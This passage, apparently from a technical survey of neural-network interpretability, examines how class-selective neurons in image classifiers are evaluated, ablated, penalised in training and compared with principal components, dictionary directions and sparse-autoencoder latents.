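The correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept over all images reflects both kinds of error. It was also one of the five scores that passed the sanity tests of Oikarinen and colleagues described earlier. But it is expensive to measure with human ratings: at 0.4 cents per rating, having three people judge each of 50,000 images costs about $600 per concept.

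A small random sample doesn't solve the problem, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none, and the correlation can't be computed. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses importance sampling. Images are more useful for estimating the correlation if both the activation and the concept's presence are far from their averages, so the ideal sampling probability is

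q(x) ∝ |ā(x) · c̄(x)|,

where ā and c̄ are the activation and the concept's presence after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Since c̄ is unknown before the study, SigLIP provides a rough estimate. The actual sampling distribution is 80% this estimate and 20% uniform, so that every image has some chance of selection. To correct for the uneven sampling, each image gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), with p(x) the uniform probability. An image that is 50 times as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling counts one fiftieth as much.

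The second problem is that the raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave wrong answers about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, most "yes" answers would then be mistakes. The study uses Bayes' theorem to combine the three answers for each image with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, two "yes" answers out of three give

(0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05) / (0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05 + 0.23² × 0.77 × 0.95) = 0.15.

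A majority vote would have counted the concept as present, although the probability is only 15%. Even three "yes" answers raise the probability to 66%. The prior can be the same for all images, or SigLIP can supply one for each image.

In validation tests, the sampling method cut the number of images needed about 13-fold and the Bayesian method cut the ratings per image about threefold, which together reduced the total number of ratings about 40-fold. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), estimated a 150-fold reduction. It measured an error rate of only 13%, on five neurons with unambiguous concepts, so the size of the reduction depends a good deal on the test.

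The main study covered 100 neurons from layer4 of ResNet-50 and 100 from the last block of ViT-B/16. Five methods each proposed one concept per neuron. They were CLIP-Dissect, the weighted sum with a single concept, INVERT, which chooses the class or broader category with the highest AUC, and DnD and MAIA, which are built on language models. For each neuron and concept, three people rated each of 180 images, at a total cost of $2,160. The table gives the average correlations with each kind of prior.

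| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, same prior for all | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, same prior for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one concept | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| DnD | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The weighted sum came first in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the prior. SigLIP helped choose the weighted sum's concepts, so a SigLIP prior may favour them. With the same prior for all images, the weighted sum's lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43). The significance test treated the methods as separate samples even though they described the same neurons. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so the weighted sum may still have a small real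 advantage.

*Beyond Top Activations* attributes the result to the weighted sum being the only tested method optimised for the entire activation range. This isn't quite right, because INVERT's score, AUC, also depends on the order of all the images, and INVERT did no better than CLIP-Dissect overall. Using the full range is apparently not enough if the score works poorly for rare concepts, as AUC does. The explanation fits DnD and MAIA better, because they start from the strongest images and tend to produce overly specific descriptions that fit those images but miss much of what activates the neuron less strongly.

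For some neurons, a single concept and a few top images may well be enough. Neuron 2187 of ViT-B/16 seems to be active only for mountain goats and Alpine ibex, and its label had a correlation above 0.5 in the crowdsourced study. In their automated test, Oikarinen and Weng found transformer neurons with correlations above 0.9, which they did not see in convolutional networks. They report that the transformer neurons mostly either have a single clear concept or are very hard to interpret. A neuron in either group can have a few coherent top images, so determining which group it belongs to requires a test on the full range of activations.

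## Does a network need its class-selective neurons?

Class-conditional distributions describe what makes a neuron active, but not whether the network uses that activity to classify images. To find out, researchers either remove neurons from a trained network or train a new network with a penalty on selectivity. Removing one selective neuron usually lowers overall accuracy only slightly, but it can make the network much worse at recognizing a particular class. Networks trained to be much less selective often classify about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better.

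### Ablating single neurons

Ablating a neuron means fixing its activation at one value, usually zero, so that it no longer depends on the image. Morcos and colleagues ablated one neuron at a time in three networks and measured how much the loss on test images rose. They then compared this increase with the neuron's class selectivity index, the score based on class means.

If networks relied mainly on selective neurons, ablating the most selective ones should do the most damage. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when ablated. In the 11-layer CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. In the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating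 unselective ones. Measuring selectivity with mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

The negative correlation could come partly from mixing layers. Selectivity rises with depth, while ablation did the most damage in early layers, so pooling all layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation for each layer separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed none. So in the early layers, selective neurons do seem to matter less than unselective neurons in the same layer.

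The effect of ablation also depends on the value that replaces the activation. In CIFAR-10 networks, fixing feature maps at their average over the training images did more damage than fixing them at zero. This may be surprising, because the average is closer to a neuron's typical output. A possible reason is the spike at zero. Many neurons are often inactive, so later layers are trained on inputs with many zeros, whereas a constant average weakly signals the neuron's feature for every image. The experiment ablated many neurons in succession, so these small errors could add up.

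Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalise well depend less on individual neurons of any kind. They ablated neurons in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed. A larger area under this curve means the network is more tolerant of ablation. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and training images, the five that generalised best were more tolerant than the five that generalised worst. In another experiment, across 96 combinations of training settings, the area under the curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

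Batch normalisation, which lowers the selectivity index, also made networks more tolerant of ablation. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons may harm performance. The evidence is indirect, because the random ablations removed both selective and unselective neurons, and batch normalisation changes many things besides selectivity.

### Losses in particular classes

The overall loss can understate how much a selective neuron matters to its class. Suppose that a neuron is active for only one of 1,000 equally common classes. Setting it to zero affects only 0.1% of images, so it lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies that whole class. A neuron that is active for 500 classes can affect half of all images. If ablating either neuron raises the overall loss by the same amount, the increase per image on which the neuron is active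 is 500 times as large for the selective one. The difference is smaller in real convolutional layers, where most neurons have a slightly positive average activation on nearly every image.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how ablating individual neurons changed accuracy on each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet and on the 365 scene classes of Places. One conv5 neuron in the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

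The classes have equally many test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

overall drop = (sum of the 365 class drops) / 365.

A drop of 0.2 points in overall accuracy corresponds to changes in class accuracy that sum to 73 points across the 365 classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms alone account for 38 of those points. Removing another neuron, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which by itself lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365 = 0.14 points. Removing a single conv5 neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points in over half of cases, but never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

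Some of these losses could be chance, because each is the largest of 365 class drops. Places has 200 validation images per class. Suppose an ablation changes whether the network is right on a random 5% of images, equally often in either direction. Each class's accuracy then shifts with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the largest drop is nearly 5 points, so drops above 10 points are probably real. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with 50 validation images each, the same calculation gives a largest drop of about 10 points, so a drop of that size could easily be chance.

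As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of neurons. They multiplied a layer's activations by a random rotation matrix, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they ablated a single neuron. Losing one dimension of the layer therefore does not fully explain the damage that ablating a neuron does to particular classes.

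Removing more selective neurons did less damage overall, as in the earlier study, but more damage to the worst-hit class. The two papers are therefore compatible, as Zhou and colleagues argue. Both found that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, and only the second measured the damage to individual classes.

A neuron's selectivity also gives some indication of which class will lose the most accuracy when the neuron is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the neuron's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They trained it on 768 conv5 neurons from three networks and tested it on 512 from two others. It was right for 38.1% of the test neurons, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Using Network Dissection's overlap scores instead raised this to 38.7%, a difference of only three neurons. Accuracy might improve with more training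 neurons.

*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* also found that the neurons whose ablation most affected a class in its clothing network were not the same group as those most selective for it. Ablating a few neurons even improved accuracy for one class.

### Redundant neurons

A neuron can also seem unimportant because others do the same job. Suppose a network recognises a bus when the bus score exceeds 10, and three bus neurons each add 6 to that score. Removing any one of them leaves a score of 12, so each looks useless when ablated alone. Removing two leaves 6, and the network no longer recognises the bus. Leavitt and Morcos consider this a serious weakness of single-neuron ablation, since a property critical to the network may be present in several neurons.

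Training can encourage such copies. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to whole channels in conv5, ablating a conv5 neuron did much less damage to the class it affected most. Neurons in the preceding layer became more important to particular classes, and the network's accuracy was 2% lower. So the damage from ablating a neuron depends on how the network learned to distribute information, as well as on what the neuron responds to.

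Zhou and colleagues removed conv5 neurons one after another, each time choosing the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy for a chosen class. On average, accuracy for that class fell by about 28 percentage points after five neurons and more than 40 after ten, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. So a class can depend heavily on a small group of neurons. Those neurons aren't necessarily class-selective, because the procedure chose them by their effect on accuracy, not by their selectivity.

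Experiments that remove neurons in order of selectivity have produced conflicting results. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues confirmed the earlier results for single neurons, but their cumulative ablations suggested that selectivity is beneficial. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet-50, whose layers form four successive modules. They found that removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons at random in the first three modules, but more damage in the last.

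Depth may explain part of the disagreement. Amjad and colleagues found that selectivity mattered in small fully connected networks, whose hidden layers are all close to the output, and it also mattered in the last module of ResNet-50. But redundancy can't explain why removing selective neurons as a group from the earlier modules reduced accuracy less than removing random neurons. The unselective neurons there evidently contributed more to accuracy.

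### Training with a penalty on selectivity

Ablation tests a network that learned to work with the neuron in place. A network that never had selective neurons might have found another way to classify the same images. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added selectivity to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · μ_SI.

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is −log of the probability the network gives to the correct class. μ_SI is the selectivity index averaged first over the neurons in each layer and then over layers, so that layers with many neurons don't dominate. It excludes the output layer. Selectivity is penalised when α is negative and rewarded when α is positive.

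With α = −1, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13. Raising the probability of the correct class by about 14% on every image would reduce the loss by the same amount, so the network has a considerable incentive to become less selective. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting, with these results:

| Network and data | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
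|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times lower (0.35 to 0.22) | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times lower (0.35 to 0.12) | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| Similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |
| Similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

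Rewarding selectivity instead lowered accuracy. In ResNet-18, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest positive α tested and was only about 25% at α = 5. ResNet-20 lost accuracy even faster. Most neurons were still active on at least 80% of images after accuracy had clearly declined, so the networks hadn't simply reached a high selectivity index by switching most neurons off.

Any strong extra term in the loss can interfere with learning, so the drop in accuracy at high positive α doesn't by itself show that selectivity is harmful. Comparing the penalty and the reward at equal strength is more informative. At a strength of 2, networks trained with the penalty were 6% more accurate than those trained with the reward. The results are fairly strong evidence that these networks normally learn more selectivity than they need.

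It is less certain that the gain on Tiny ImageNet comes from lower class selectivity itself. During training, Leavitt and Morcos computed the index on each small batch of images. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a batch of 256, for example, would contain only one or two images of most classes. The penalty would then discourage a neuron from responding strongly to any single image, whatever its class. This could improve accuracy by preventing the network from memorising individual training images. The index also fell on the full test set, so the penalty did reduce class selectivity, but the two effects are hard to separate.

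### Did the selectivity move elsewhere?

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading a selective response over several neurons. Suppose that neuron n₁ has class means of (10, 0, 0, 0) and n₂ has (0, 10, 0, 0), so that both have an index of 1. The network could replace them with

p = 2n₁ + n₂ and q = n₁ + 2n₂.

The class means of p are (20, 10, 0, 0) and those of q are (10, 20, 0, 0). Both have an index of 0.71, but the next layer can recover n₁ exactly as (2p − q)/3. The individual neurons would be less selective, but a weighted sum of them would be as selective as before.

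Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Given two networks' activations on the same images, CCA finds weighted sums of one network's activations that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. Rotating or otherwise mixing a network's neurons in a reversible linear way, as in the example, doesn't change the result.

Two networks that start from different random weights differ somewhat even after identical training. As a baseline, Leavitt and Morcos used the CCA distance between networks trained with the same penalty, which they compared with the distance between penalised and ordinary networks. If the penalty only mixed the neurons, the two distances should be about equal. But penalised networks were significantly further from ordinary ones than from each other, except at the weakest penalty in ResNet-18. The stronger the penalty,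 the more the representations differed.

They also searched directly for the weighted sum of neurons with the highest selectivity index. This maximum fell as the penalty increased, which shouldn't have happened if selectivity had only moved from single neurons into weighted sums. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it stayed about the same at every penalty strength, so selectivity there may well have moved into weighted sums. The output layer computes class scores as weighted sums, so the layers close to it must have some selective sums.

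Neither test rules out that a later layer uses a ReLU to recover a selective response. For example, a neuron's input before its ReLU might be 8 for every image of one class and either −8 or 0, equally often, for images of three other classes. After the ReLU, its class means are (8, 0, 0, 0) and its index is 1. If training raises the neuron's bias by 8, the outputs become 16 for the first class and 0 or 8 for the others. The class means are then (16, 4, 4, 4), and the index falls to 0.6. Rescaling this neuron cannot bring the index back to 1, but a neuron in the next layer can restore the original output by subtracting 8 and applying its own ReLU.

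The experiments show that convolutional networks can do without neurons whose average activation strongly favours one class. The networks may still need informative neurons, because a neuron with a low index can still carry information about the class.

### Robustness

The effect of selectivity also depends on the test images. In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied the same penalty to ResNet-18 and ResNet-20, then altered the test images in two ways.

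Natural corruptions are the kinds of damage that make ordinary photographs low in quality. On corrupted versions of Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, less selective networks did better, by up to 4% on Tiny ImageNet. The penalty also raises accuracy on clean Tiny ImageNet images, which could account for some of the gain. But the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy improved as well, for 12 of 15 types of corruption on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of 19 on CIFAR-10.

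Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute which small change to each pixel most increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂loss/∂x),

where x is the image and ε limits how much each pixel changes. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, repeats such steps. Less selective networks were more vulnerable to both.

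A likely reason, which Leavitt and Morcos found, is that the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels were larger in less selective networks, so a small change in the most sensitive direction had a larger effect. This needn't make the networks worse on natural corruptions, which aren't aimed in that direction. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values and the gradient of a class score has length 10. A change of length 1 along the gradient shifts the score by 10, whereas a change of the same length in a random direction typically shifts it by only 10/√10,000 = 0.1. Natural corruptions aren't random directions either, but they are presumably much less aligned with the gradient than an attack is.

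They suggest that the number of dimensions over which activations vary also matters. They estimated it by counting the principal components (uncorrelated weighted sums of neurons) needed to cover 90% of the variance in a layer. In less selective networks, altered images changed the activations along more dimensions, and adversarial changes affected more dimensions of the early layers than natural corruptions did. This fits the idea that distributed representations give an attacker more directions to exploit, but the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

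### Early training

If networks can do without much of their selectivity, why do they learn it? Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 over 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

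They ablated neurons at various points in training and expressed the remaining accuracy relative to the network's accuracy at that point. In the first and third modules, removing selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, though the trend was less clear in the second. The effect of removing random neurons stayed roughly constant. Even in the early epochs, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the most selective ones.

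Ranadive and colleagues tested this more directly by applying the penalty to the first three modules at a strength of α = −20. Networks trained with the penalty from the start (epoch 0) ended with clearly lower accuracy, but they did almost as well as ordinary networks when it began at any epoch from 1 to 5, so only the first epoch seemed critical. Adding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help.

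These results are compatible with the gains from the milder penalty in ResNet-18. With α = −1, applying the penalty from the beginning also made little difference in ResNet-50. Networks apparently tolerate a moderate reduction in early selectivity but not its near-complete suppression.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that class selectivity early in training is a shortcut. At the start of training, early and late layers represent images in similar ways, so the network behaves almost like a single linear layer. Later layers could then use simple class-selective responses from early layers, received through the ResNet's skip connections, which let information bypass layers. Once the later layers had learned better features, they would no longer need these responses. The similarity between layers did fall after the first few epochs, but the paper presents the explanation as speculation.

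The harm may also come from the size of the penalty. If the mean index is 0.4, a strength of 20 adds 8 to the loss. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so at first training could reduce the loss more by making the neurons less selective than by improving classification. The problem with small batches is worse here too. A batch of 256 images leaves out most of the 1,000 classes, and most of the classes in it appear only once. If the index was computed from such batches, as in the original method, the penalty discouraged nearly any difference in a neuron's activation between images, at the stage of training when learning such differences mattered most.

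Testing an equally strong penalty on something unrelated to class, also from the first epoch, would help to decide between these explanations. Another reason for caution is that when Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty after the first few epochs, the networks slowly recovered over 20 or more.

### Relying on selective neurons without needing them

Ablation can show that a particular network relies on a class-selective neuron, but not that every network needs one, so the ablation results are compatible with the training results. The AlexNet trained on Places relies on its bed neuron to recognise youth hostels, but a network trained with a penalty on selectivity could recognise them from several neurons that each respond to many kinds of room.

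The results on groups of neurons from ResNet-50 and from small fully connected networks are harder to reconcile. Testing all hidden layers of both kinds of network with the same selectivity score and order of removal would show whether depth explains the difference. Selectivity's effect on robustness also depends on the type of perturbation, since penalizing selectivity improved accuracy on natural corruptions but reduced it under adversarial attack.

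### Activation and contribution

Selectivity may poorly predict the damage from removing a neuron because it measures only when the neuron is active, not how later layers use its activation. One way to estimate that use is to calculate the neuron's contribution to an output y as a · ∂y/∂a, where a is its activation. *PURE* calculates contributions to a neuron in the next layer the same way.

If a neuron has an activation of 10 and a weight of −0.5 to the bus score, it contributes −5 to that score. The neuron could be most active for buses and still lower the bus score. If the weight is zero, the neuron contributes nothing to the score, however selective it is.

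Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, computed contributions for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They took y to be the score of the class the network ranked highest for each image. They used integrated gradients, a refinement that averages the derivative over ten steps between a baseline and the image, so that a layer's contributions approximately add up to the change in the score. For each image, fewer neurons had sizeable contributions than sizeable activations.

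They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of neurons that tend to contribute together, which they call modes. They scored each image for how strongly each mode was present and correlated these scores with class membership. In ResNet-50, modes based on contributions correlated more strongly with classes than modes based on activations, especially in intermediate layers.

This comparison favours contributions, because they already depend on the class the network predicts. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for every image and has a weight of 1 to the bus score and 0 to all others. Its activation gives no information about the class, but its contribution to the highest-ranked class is 5 when the network predicts a bus and 0 otherwise. If the network is accurate, this contribution correlates almost perfectly with the bus class. The autoencoder receives no class labels, as Melander and colleagues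 point out, but the predicted class still affects its input.

Their ablation experiments are better evidence that contributions capture what the network uses. For each class, they found the mode most correlated with it, removed the neurons with the highest weights in that mode, and compared the damage to that class with the damage to another class chosen at random. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of a layer's neurons, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy, while other classes were largely unaffected. Across classes, they needed to remove fewer neurons to destroy recognition of the target class when they chose neurons by contribution than when they chose them by activation.

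The difference between neurons that correlate with a class and neurons the network uses to recognize it is clearer in the vision transformer ViT-B. Modes based on activations correlated more strongly with classes than modes based on contributions did, but removing neurons chosen by contribution damaged the target class more, relative to other classes, than removing neurons chosen by activation. In the deeper half of the network, when Melander and colleagues removed neurons chosen by activation from the main stream of information between blocks, the damage was greater for other classes than for the target class.

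They suggest that some of these neurons represent a class while suppressing the network's response to it. The effects were weaker than in ResNet-50, and each trial used only ten target classes with ten images per class, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result again shows that a neuron's activation can closely follow a class without helping the network recognise it.

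## Are single neurons the right thing to measure?

If the aim is to find out what a layer represents, single neurons are often not the best thing to measure. A layer's output for one image is a vector h = (a₁, a₂, …, a_m), with one activation per neuron, and the next layer receives it through weighted sums. Any such sum,

v · h = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_m a_m,

also gives one number per image. It therefore has class-conditional distributions, a class profile and selectivity scores, just as a neuron does. The weights v define a direction in the space of activations. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

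### A direction that separates two classes

Suppose two neurons both respond more strongly to brighter photographs. Brightness s is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, for buses and butterflies alike. A bus gives the activations (s + 1, s), and a butterfly gives (s, s + 1).

The first neuron's activation ranges from 1 to 10 for buses and from 0 to 9 for butterflies, so its two distributions overlap almost completely. Its AUC for buses is 0.595 and its maximum informedness is 0.1. The second neuron is just as poor at picking out butterflies. But the difference a₁ − a₂ is 1 for every bus and −1 for every butterfly, which gives an AUC of 1. The network can use this difference, since a ReLU neuron in the next layer with weights of 1 and −1 would output 1 for every bus and 0 for every butterfly.

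The class selectivity index doesn't work for this direction, because the class means are 1 and −1 and add up to zero.

In a layer of 4,096 neurons, some weighted sum of activations will separate almost any two groups drawn from 4,000 images, even if the labels are random. A separating direction found using class labels is therefore informative only if it also separates new images. The methods below choose their directions without class labels.

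### Neurons and random directions

Earlier work had found that random weighted sums of neurons looked as interpretable as single neurons. *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced the method of the same name, tested this on the 256 conv5 channels of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. It applied a random rotation to the activations, which replaces each neuron with a weighted sum of many neurons. The rotation loses no information because it can be reversed. If most directions matched some concept, the method should have found about as many different concepts after the rotation as before.

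The number fell, and larger rotations lowered it further. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet and again found a significant drop.

Neurons in this layer are therefore not arbitrary directions. But a random mixture of 256 channels is a weak baseline, and some carefully chosen directions could still be better than neurons.

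### Principal components

In principal component analysis, the first component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to all earlier components.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares principal components with neurons in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. It compares them on how much of a layer's activity a set of directions accounts for, which it calls completeness, and on whether people can make sense of each direction.

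One measure of completeness was the share of a layer's variance that the top directions explain. In the first fully connected layer (fc6), the first 42 components explained 80% of the variance, while explaining the same share with neurons took the 2,782 with the highest variance, about two thirds of the layer. The components were certain to do at least as well as neurons, because no other 42 directions at right angles to each other can explain more variance. But the size of the gap means that the activations of different neurons are strongly correlated.

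For the other measure, Dey and colleagues removed components in order of decreasing variance and recorded the accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. This is also partly due to variance, because removing the top 42 components of fc6 removes far more of the layer's activity than removing 42 neurons. A fairer comparison would remove equal amounts of variance.

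Interpretability was measured by showing 22 participants two rows of image patches for each direction, one ordered from low to high values and the other with the same patches shuffled. They had to pick the row with a coherent transition. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the differences were largest in conv2 and the first two fully connected layers.

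The choice of patches may have favoured components. For each point along a direction, Dey and colleagues chose the patches whose activations across the whole layer were closest to that point. A single neuron contributes little to this distance, so the other neurons largely determine which patches appear. The row of patches for a neuron may therefore change little from one end to the other, even if the neuron responds to something clear.

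Dey and colleagues conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should use a basis such as principal components instead of neurons. Their results support this best for someone who can look at only a few dozen directions and wants to cover as much of the layer's activity as possible. The results don't show that components are more selective for classes. In the two-neuron example, the first component, (a₁ + a₂)/√2, accounts for 97% of the variance (16.5 out of 17) but gives no information about the class, because it only measures brightness. The component that separates buses from butterflies perfectly accounts for the other 3%.

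### Directions that people recognise

Dictionary learning looks for directions that correspond to recurring patterns, and it doesn't require them to be at right angles. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find such directions easier to recognise than neurons. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table A of activations (a row per image, a column per neuron) as

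A ≈ Z · Dᵀ.

Each column of D is a direction, Z contains the strength of each direction in each image, and neither contains negative numbers.

They took 80 neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. For each neuron, they learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated it most, then paired the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest in those images.

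In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or the direction and nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Random guessing would be correct half the time. The three experiments recruited 481 people.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
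| ResNet-50, similar categories in both panels | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, similar categories in both panels | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes answer correctly by noticing that only one panel showed monkeys, without recognising the pattern that activated the neuron. The other two experiments therefore took the contrasting images from the same or related classes. With this control, the advantage of dictionary directions in ResNet-50 rose from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points.

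These differences are larger after correcting for guessing. If participants recognise the pattern in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. Accuracies of 76.2% and 85.1% then correspond to recognising the pattern in 52% and 70% of trials.

Colin and colleagues also used a gradient-based measure to check that the directions matter to the network's decisions. Directions were about as important as their paired neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG-16. Recognition of dictionary directions improved with depth in both networks, but the correlation with depth was not significant for neurons after correction for multiple tests.

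Neurons alone can also give a misleading comparison between networks. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 did about equally well when participants judged neurons, but ResNet-50 did better when they judged dictionary directions. A possible reason is that ResNet-50 spreads its patterns over more neurons. For a direction d in a layer of p neurons, Colin and colleagues measured this with

(√p − |d|₁/|d|₂) / (√p − 1),

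where |d|₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and |d|₂ is the length of d. The score is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for equal weights on all neurons. It averaged 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer of 256 neurons, directions spread evenly over 100 and about 86 neurons would have these scores, so the difference between the networks is statistically clear but modest.

One weakness of the study is that it relies on strong activations, since the images came from the top 150 for each neuron or direction. Each direction also came from a small dictionary fitted to the images that most strongly activated one neuron. The results therefore show that a neuron's response often contains a clearer pattern than the neuron displays as a whole. Colin and colleagues leave open whether one dictionary for a full layer would do as well.

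### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are active for any one image. In the simplest version, it computes

z = ReLU(E(h − b)) and ĥ = Dz + b,

where z contains the latents and ĥ is an attempt to reconstruct h. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vector b to reduce

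|h − ĥ|² + λ · Σ |z_i|,

which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active latents. Since there can be more latents than neurons, an autoencoder may be able to give each feature its own latent even if the layer stores its features in superposition.

One can compute class profiles for latents the same way as for neurons. *SALVE* (2025) does this for a ResNet-18 trained on a small subset of ImageNet, averaging each latent over the images of a class and ranking the latents by the absolute value of this mean. The ranking finds latents that are consistently strong for the class, but it doesn't measure selectivity, because a latent with a mean of 5 in every class could rank first for all of them.

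For a comparison with neurons, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained autoencoders on ImageNet activations from CLIP's image encoder, a large vision transformer. It scored latents and original neurons by how similar the images that activate them are. The score needs no class labels and uses all images, not only the strongest. For each pair of images n and m,

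- s_nm is their similarity according to DINOv2;
- r_nm is the product of the two activations, after rescaling the neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1.

The monosemanticity score is the average similarity weighted by r,

MS = Σ r_nm · s_nm / Σ r_nm.

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but latents that are mostly inactive could not then reach the scores near 1 that the paper reports.)

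The best latents scored far higher than the best neurons. In layer 11, the highest-scoring original neuron scored 0.01. With as many latents as neurons, the best latent scored 0.61 or 0.84, depending on the type of autoencoder. With 64 times as many, it scored 1.00. To check the score against human judgment, people compared pairs of image sets and chose the one more focused on one thing. They agreed with the score in 79% of cases overall, and in 93.5% when the two sets' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

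Much of the gap probably comes from how often the neurons are active. CLIP's neurons in these layers have no ReLU directly before them, so an ordinary image usually lands near the middle of the rescaled range. If a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 for 50 koala photographs and 0.5 for 49,950 other images, pairs of koalas make up only 0.0004% of the total weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. If the other images had an activation of 0, the neuron's 50 strongest images would be the same, but the score would be the similarity among the koalas, perhaps 0.9.

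The result therefore shows that an active latent is much more informative about the image than a moderately active neuron is. It doesn't show that the images that activate CLIP's neurons most strongly have little in common. Comparing the best of many latents with the best of fewer neurons also favours the latents, and a latent that is active on only two nearly identical photographs would score near 1. Unequal numbers can't explain the whole difference, because the best latents still scored far higher in the autoencoders with no more latents than neurons.

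### Distances between distributions

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared neurons and latents by their whole distributions, but in language models. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if a neuron has the same activation distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. For k concepts,

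D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) · Σ H(p(a | c))] / log₂ k ),

where M is the average of the k distributions and H is entropy in bits. The part in square brackets is the mutual information between activation and concept when all concepts are equally common. Neurons A, B and C from the earlier sections, with 0.54, 0.61 and 0.81 bits about four classes, therefore have distances of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.64.

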